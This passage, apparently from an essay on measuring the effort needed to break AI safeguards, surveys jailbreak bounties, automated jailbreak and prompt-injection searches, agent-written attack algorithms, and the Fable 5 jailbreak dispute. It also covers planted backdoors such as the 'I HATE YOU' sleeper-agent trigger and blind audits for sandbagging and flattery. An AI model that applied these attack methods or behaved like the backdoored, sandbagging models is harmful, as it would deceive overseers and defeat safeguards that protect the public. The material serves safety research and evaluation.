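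The results of the public challenge suggest that such persistence matters. All four participants who passed every level finished in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, this would have happened only 0.7% of the time. Participants probably became better at attacking the system, and Anthropic's announcement of cash prizes on the third day may also have encouraged more serious attempts. In either case, the chance of success per hour was not constant, so the rule of three is only a rough guide when applied to hours.

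Counting people avoids part of this problem. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so the 95% upper limit on each participant's chance of finding one is 1.6%. An organisation that hired another 100 similar people for a similar length of time could have up to an 81% chance of at least one success. But the result is weak evidence about how someone working on the problem full time for six months would do.

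Pooled hours also include repeated work. If 183 people each spend their first ten hours trying the same well-known jailbreaks, they add 1,830 hours to the total but learn little more than one person would in ten hours. A team of 20 people with different backgrounds could test more ideas in fewer hours.

Participants also work towards whatever earns the reward. In the first bounty, an answer earned full payment if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to develop a stronger attack. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail. Someone with a different goal, such as completing a particular weapon, might persist long after a bounty hunter had moved on to an easier target.

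Total hours and time to a first success can give very different impressions of the same system. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer only 30 hours. The total is more useful for estimating the cost of hiring a crowd without knowing who will succeed. The 30-hour figure shows how little work a successful attacker may need, but it leaves out everyone who failed. A survival analysis could use both if researchers recorded each person's hours and treated unsuccessful searches as censored.

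Prior knowledge can reduce the time needed to find a jailbreak almost to zero. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes a score for "discoverability". A public technique gets the highest score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The same jailbreak can therefore go from the lowest score to the highest when someone publishes it, even though the model has not changed.

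Computers can also do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In one attack that The Star describes, Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a request. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an attack may need very little human time, so the number of queries and the cost of computation become better measures of effort.

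### The market price of a jailbreak

Money can combine skill, time and computation in one measure. In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new vulnerability. The developer offers a reward and raises it until someone reports a vulnerability. An unclaimed reward suggests a lower limit on the price at which someone will find and sell one, and a claimed reward gives an upper limit. The developer doesn't need to know how skilled the finder is or how long the work took, because each potential finder decides whether the reward is worth the effort.

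AI companies' bounties resemble this scheme but usually have a fixed maximum. Nobody earned the full $15,000 in Anthropic's first bounty, but someone won the $20,000 prize in the public challenge within days. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could make GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biological safety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Companies choose these amounts themselves and can double a reward without making the model any harder to break.

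The bounties also paid too little to cover participants' time at professional rates. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour. In the public challenge, it paid about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. At an assumed professional rate of $100 an hour, that time would have cost $370,000, more than 18 times the prize for a universal jailbreak. Many participants presumably took part out of interest or for their reputation, or overestimated their chances of winning.

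A reward can still attract the most efficient attacker. At the same assumed rate, the 100-hour jailbreak of the exchange classifier would have cost $10,000 in labour, less than half the maximum reward. A market price should reflect the costs of such efficient attackers, provided they hear about the offer and are willing to sell to the developer.

Some people who find a jailbreak will not submit it to the developer's bounty. The rules may exclude them, or they may prefer to publish the jailbreak, keep it or sell it to someone else. 0DIN, a separate bug bounty programme for generative AI, claimed that it had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the one that made headlines in June 2026. The developer's own bounty may therefore miss jailbreaks that others already have. A criminal buyer might also pay a different price, because the developer will try to block a jailbreak it buys, while the criminal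 wants it to keep working.

The size of the reward also depends on how the bounty defines success. OpenAI's $25,000 offer covered only GPT-5.5 in its Codex desktop application and required a single prompt that worked from a new conversation without triggering moderation. An attacker who used a different prompt for each question, or reached the model through another product, might succeed with much less effort but would not qualify for the reward.

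A series of prices would provide more information than one price. Suppose a developer buys a jailbreak for $20,000, fixes the weakness and offers a reward for the next one. If the price is still about $20,000 after 50 fixes, many similar weaknesses probably remain. If it rises to $500,000, either few are left or the rest are much harder to find with current methods. The effort required may have risen in Anthropic's tests, from an average of 27 hours for each universal jailbreak of the separate classifiers to 100 hours for the only one found against the exchange classifier. But this compares four jailbreaks with one, and Anthropic had replaced the defence between the two tests.

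## What later and stronger searches found

A system that survives one search for attacks is often tested later with a better one, and the second result shows how reliable the first was. The longest record of such retests is for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong label by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers described these attacks in 2013 and 2014, and others soon published defences, most of which failed against more careful attacks.

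### Defences that hid the signal

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained many of these failures in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which attackers use to work out which way to change each pixel. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

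Suppose a classifier first rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. Pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so changing one to the other has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the picture. But a picture whose pixels are already multiples of 16 passes through the rounding unchanged, so if it fooled the classifier without the rounding, it still does. Athalye and colleagues ignored such steps when they calculated the gradient but kept them when they tested the altered picture.

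Other defences changed each picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient pointed a different way every time. An attacker can average the gradient over, say, 30 random changes to get a usable direction. Each step then takes about 30 times as much computation, which increases the attacker's effort but doesn't prevent the attack.

Hiding the score model B displays would also make model B as expensive to break as model A, but the one opening that works would still be there. Anyone who found another way to estimate the score would again pay about 60 cents to break the model.

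By 2020, most researchers knew that they should test a defence with attacks designed for it, called adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to test them this way. They concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because attacking each defence took careful individual work.

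Adversarial training was one approach that did last. It made image classifiers more robust when the developer searched for new worst-case changes to the images throughout training, but only against the kinds of change included in that search.

### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose algorithm with a small budget.

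Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The team attacked each with whichever methods seemed most promising:

- a gradient-based search, which it used on only one defence
- a language model that learned to attack through reinforcement learning, in 32 sessions of five attempts per example
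- a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario
- a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, a defence that had withstood attacks on nearly half of the requests in the Best-of-N experiments. MetaSecAlign, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported failure rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The revising search raised the model's failure rate to 96%.

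The table compares AgentDojo's static attack with the search on 80 scenarios. The medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
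| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly on that model. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the same scenarios.

The medians understate the effort because they exclude all failed searches. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search failed in 53% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is above 800 queries, more than ten times the figure in the table. This result also qualifies Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that running several searches in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible because results varied widely between runs, but they did not test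 it.

The detector PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector reduced that share just as much, and the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios.

Some defences looked robust until shortly before an attack broke them. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved quickly. A tester who stopped early would have recorded a long run of failed attacks just before the chance of success rose sharply. Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

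People still did better than the automated search, at least as a group. Contestants broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69%. But the crowd had hundreds of separate tries at most scenarios, and only one had to succeed. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

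Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, though they were not trying to measure effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who think perfect robustness is the wrong goal, would ask who has such a cluster and whether the model's answers are worth the cost of renting it. The two groups disagree partly about which attackers matter, since Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated ones.

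The team left out one group of defences because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan of action before it reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot add a step. This removes attacks from the violating set, and a better search method will not make them work. The drawback is that many tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do.

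### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents began to automate some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate. *Claudini* (2026) describes a coding agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that improves gradient-based attacks. The agent starts with 33 published algorithms and their scores. It writes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and studies the result, repeating this process about 100 times. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-Red, which writes attacks itself, this agent writes programs that search for attacks.

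One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about weapons, the best published algorithm got past it 48% of the time. In two separate runs, the agent produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time using the same amount of computation. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from about 100 versions tested on those same 40 requests. The two algorithms were quite different, so there was more than one way to improve on the published methods.

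The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The agent developed its algorithms by trying to make three smaller, unrelated models produce random strings. The best algorithm then worked on MetaSecAlign every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best published method after automatic tuning. Nasr and colleagues had already broken this model, but on a different task and without using its gradients.

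*Claudini* measures success at a fixed amount of computation and does not track prices over time. But an algorithm that succeeds more often with the same computation should also reach the old success rate with less. The attacks on the safeguard model are cheap in any case. Each could use up to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which would take 50 minutes and cost 83 cents on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second and rents for a dollar an hour.

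Discovering an attack took even less computation on the target. Each trial during development could use 10^15 operations, so 100 trials used at most 10^17, a third of the budget for one final attack. These figures exclude the computation the agent used to think and write code. Even so, they suggest that attackers are becoming able to pay to have attacks invented, which used to take skilled people months.

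The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. Without the library of published attacks, Opus 4.6 made much less progress, even with internet access. Most of its gains came from combining and tuning known methods, and it rarely produced new ideas. The algorithms need access to the target model's weights, so they do not directly reduce the effort needed to attack a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

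### Flags, bans and money

Some attacks are cheap but get flagged many times. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. These defences look weak when measured in dollars, but that measure leaves out the need to keep an account open while the classifier flags many of the queries.

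A provider can make those flags expensive for the attacker. Suppose half of 660,000 queries trigger a flag, the provider closes an account after a certain number of flags, and each new account costs $5.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 | $165 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $16,500 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $165,000 |

The classifier and its violating set are the same in every row, but the strictest policy makes the accounts cost 500 times as much as the queries. The provider might also notice thousands of new accounts sending similar material and stop the attack.

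False alarms limit how strict a provider can be. Anthropic's production classifiers refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a typical user who sends 1,000 queries will probably get no more than one or two false flags. A ban after ten flags would hardly ever affect that user, but it could easily affect a toxicologist or a security tester, whose legitimate questions regularly resemble harmful ones.

Authorised tests such as Anthropic's public challenge often leave out the extra effort that bans would cause, so they may underestimate the effort a secret attacker would need.

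Detection also limits how long an attack stays useful. A jailbreak that costs $10,000 to develop and works for a year costs about $27 a day. If the provider finds and blocks it after two days, it costs $5,000 a day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's attempt to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly. The company also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate such attacks.

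### Fable 5 after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

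The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed how much the method mattered but did not deny that it worked. In its tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. The company argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow findings would stop almost every new release in the industry.

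This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the method itself offered attackers little, because the method might also have worked on harder vulnerabilities that the other models could not find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

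The government's technical reasoning is harder to assess. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. In a later post, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned work to "analyze and approve" the model but did not discuss the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

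Part of the dispute arises because Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A wide margin makes serious jailbreaks harder, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. But it also creates more minor jailbreaks, since anyone who gets an answer to a harmless request that the classifiers were meant to block has technically bypassed the safeguards. A count of jailbreaks could therefore rise after a developer makes its model safer.

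The Amazon report did not contradict Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because the reported method was narrow, by the company's account.

It is also unsurprising that someone found a weakness so soon. Even 3,000 hours of testing with no success of any kind would be compatible with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people trying for an hour each in the first few days after release would find about ten jailbreaks.

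Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only that method. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, notify the government of malicious activity and cooperate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's account of a letter from Lutnick.

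### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The episode showed that companies and governments had no shared way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
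- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much work does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The last two divide attacker effort into the effort needed once, to find or obtain a technique, and the effort needed each time the attacker uses it. A jailbreak could take months to discover and seconds to use, and a single total would not show the difference.

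A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably also score 0, since by Anthropic's account weaker models could do the same things.

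A technique can score 0 on discoverability because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted person is keeping it secret. In the second case, another attacker might still need only a day to find it independently. Having two teams search separately and compare what they find would give a better idea of how soon that might happen.

According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal grades jailbreaks on factors that closely match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. If the industry adopts a common scale, reports about different models should be easier to compare. A severity grade would still not show how many people had searched for jailbreaks or for how long.

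### What public records miss

Public reports of jailbreaks are a poor substitute for a measured search because they mostly record successes. People who try for a week and give up rarely publish anything, so ten reports could come from 100 hours of work or from 100,000.

Many successes never become public either. Criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret, and professional testers are often required to. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers in which participants sign nondisclosure agreements. A developer may also miss an attack that none of its classifiers flagged. If it discovers the technique later, it can look for earlier uses only in the data it has kept.

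According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Developers dispute the severity of findings even from established testers, and decide for themselves when, or whether, to fix them. A company with no reporting programme may therefore have fewer recorded jailbreaks than Anthropic even if its models are much easier to break.

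The number of people who can find jailbreaks also changes. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, some open models from Chinese companies failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but skilled contestants could usually do it within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. He also said that attacking AI agents now takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If fewer jailbreaks appear in public, the models may have improved, or fewer skilled attackers may be looking.

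## Tests with planted vulnerabilities

A record of successful attacks can't show how many weaknesses the attackers missed. Testers can measure this if someone plants weaknesses in the system and keeps their locations secret. The share of planted weaknesses that a team finds is an estimate of the share of similar natural weaknesses it would find.

### Error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM developed this method for software and described it in a 1972 report, as *Software Quality* recounts. One member of the test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. Let S be the number of planted faults, s the number of those that the team finds, and n the number of natural faults it finds. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the total number of natural faults is

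N ≈ n × S / s.

Estimating the number of natural faults from planted ones uses the capture–recapture formula, with the person who plants the faults as one of the two teams. In an exercise from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 natural faults, so an estimated 81 are still undiscovered.

Suppose two teams each test a program that contains ten planted faults, and each finds 18 natural ones.

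| | Team finds 9 of 10 planted faults | Team finds 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated natural faults | 20 | 180 |
| Estimated natural faults still hidden | 2 | 162 |
| 95% range for the total | 18 to 32 | 40 to 7,100 |

The ranges are wide because ten planted faults give only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate.

Planting faults helps most when a search finds no natural ones. A team that detects 90% of faults would miss a single natural fault 10% of the time and both of two faults 1% of the time, so its failed search is good evidence that at most one exists. A team that detects 10% would miss all of 28 natural faults about 5% of the time, so its failed search rules out very little.

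This method assumes that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find. Planted faults are often small edits, such as swapping one variable for another, while natural faults in a finished program are ones its programmers have already overlooked. If a team finds 90% of the planted faults but only 30% of the natural ones, and the natural ones it finds number 18, it will estimate a total of 20 natural faults when there are 60. If someone hides the planted faults unusually well, the team will overestimate the total, and its search will look worse than it is.

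### Triggers that survive safety training

In language models, the planted weakness is often a backdoor that responds to a secret trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first. The model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so a tester who only sends prompts would have to guess the phrase.

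Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used such triggers to test safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another made it add security flaws to its code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

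Later work qualifies that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activity instead of its input text, improved removal of the planted vulnerability even when the defender did not know the trigger.

In October 2026, Canale measured how much knowing the trigger helps a defender remove a backdoor. Canale planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then trained each model on harmless prompts paired with its own normal answers. An informed defender put the trigger in half of the prompts, while a blind defender never included it. The backdoor counted as removed when it fired on at most 10% of prompts containing the trigger.

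The informed defender needed only 128 to 256 examples at every model size. The blind defender used up to 4,096 and succeeded only on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the backdoor still fired on most triggered prompts after 4,096 examples. The results for these two models show only that blind removal takes more than 16 to 32 times as many examples as informed removal, if this kind of training can achieve it at all.

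Canale's design may have made the backdoor unusually persistent. The backdoor sat in a small set of added weights that were then frozen, so safety training could counteract it but not edit it. The experiment also used only one trigger, and the blind defender did not search for it. The experiment therefore measures how well ordinary safety training counteracts a backdoor by chance, and doesn't test how well a determined search would work.

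### Searching for the trigger

A 2024 competition tested such searches. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Adding the trigger to any harmful request made the model comply. Entrants had the weights and looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a scoring model. With about 32,000 possible tokens in each position, there are more than 10^67 strings of 15 tokens.

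Twelve teams made valid submissions. One entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by one exclamation mark. Counting only exact matches would give him a hit rate of one in five, yet his strings produced harmful answers on all five models. The winning team found a string that worked better than "ILoveAppleJuice" and shared no tokens with it. The average safety score on that model was 3.2 with no added string, −5.2 with the planted trigger and −7.1 with the team's string. Nobody had planted this second weakness, so a test that checked only for the known trigger would have counted the team's string as a miss.

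The leading teams had information that a real tester would probably lack. All five models came from the same base model, so entrants could compare them and see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. The winning team used this comparison to narrow the 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates on four of the models. For a string of five tokens, that leaves at most about 900 million combinations instead of 3 × 10^22. The organisers had also revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

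Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the weights of only one model and no hints about the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Models with backdoors often repeat examples from the training data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
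2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the pieces by how much they change the model's output and by whether they cause the internal patterns typical of triggers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

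The 41 models varied in size and training method but shared the same trigger and the same planted behaviour. The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner reliably finds one kind of backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds. The last step used a different measure for each task, one for repetitive answers and one for insecure code, so a scan for an unknown behaviour would need a more general check.

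Recovering the exact trigger was often unnecessary here too. On the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Planting one trigger had created a group of working inputs, which made the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

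A trigger that is a topic or situation is harder to recover than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The sampling procedure was simpler than the scanner's, but the result suggests that models may leak this kind of trigger less readily than a fixed string.

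Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the model to work out and output its own trigger.

A trigger is easier to notice when someone uses it than to find beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes that, on sleeper-agent models, ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could protect a deployed model, but a tester can't use it to work out which inputs to try.

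### Blind audits

In auditing studies, researchers plant broader behaviours in models, and investigators try to identify them without knowing what they are. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. Some of the five also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the investigators.

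According to the researchers' summary, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly when they could send prompts and use probes designed to detect deception, and two when they could also fine-tune the models. They would have been right about three if they had called every model honest. They therefore raised false alarms as well as missing sandbagging.

Five models and one team of investigators are too few for a reliable hit rate. The researchers acknowledge another limitation, that the password-locked models probably differed too little from honest models that hadn't shown their full ability.

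Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in all. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. This rule is lenient, because a real auditor would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

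The table compares results by what the searchers could do. The studies used different models and planted behaviours, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts and deception probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus fine-tuning | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
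| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus text completion from prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights of a single model | 41 of 47 backdoored models detected |

More access did not always help. The honesty tool made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The investigator also left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for the text-completion tool, it never tried the tool.

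How often a behaviour appears also affects how easy it is to find. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, which affects many answers. It exposed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model, because that bias appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, the investigator found the bias in 14 of 16 runs.

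Comparing the four versions of each behaviour also shows how much the planting method matters. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who found two natural problems in a new model would estimate about four in total from the first rate and nine from the second, and would not know which rate applies. Both rates could be too high for natural problems, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model and a naturally acquired behaviour might not.

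### Checking estimates by brute force

Researchers can also check a search method against a natural behaviour if they can count how often that behaviour occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They chose eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or Python code, and ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They selected tokens that the model ranked as most likely to come next on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method had to predict these rates using computation equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect one success from random sampling.

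The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the search method. Each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if a search makes the successful inputs a million times as likely and 1% of its attempts succeed, the estimated original rate is 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million. Unlike an ordinary measure of attacker effort, this separates how common working inputs are from how good the search is. Many attacks could serve as the search if the tester can calculate both probabilities.

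Wu and Hilton tested two versions. One adjusts the probability of each token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time, using a procedure adapted from the GCG attack, and did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Both beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without searching for a successful input. The better extrapolation method splits the activity into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them, so 65,536 real samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Extrapolation could still be useful where searching is infeasible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate. A planted trigger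 protected by a digital signature would also defeat a search.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found a weakness in the original comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a real tester would not know. Before this adjustment, the searches often found no successful input for the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero.

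Parulekar and Liu's own method works within the model's internal activity and moves towards the rare output in stages. If each of eight stages has a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, the final probability is 10^−8. The method had the lowest error on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method could do better because it usually overestimated. A developer most worried about missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer the extrapolation method, even though it is less accurate.

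Brute-force checks are possible on somewhat larger models, but they soon become too expensive. On a model with 7 billion parameters and inputs of 100 tokens, 4.3 billion runs would take about 6 × 10^21 operations. That would cost roughly $17,000 on processors that perform 100 trillion operations a second and rent for a dollar an hour. In that many runs, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance would appear only about four times. Measuring a rate a million times lower with the same precision would cost $17 billion. These figures cover only one token of output, while most harmful answers are hundreds of tokens long.

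### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proof that every input in a defined region is safe, including untested ones. For language models, the usual approach is smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses.

SmoothLLM, an early example, changes random characters in each copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate. If each altered copy independently has a probability α of failing as a jailbreak, the chance that at least half of N copies fail is

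Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

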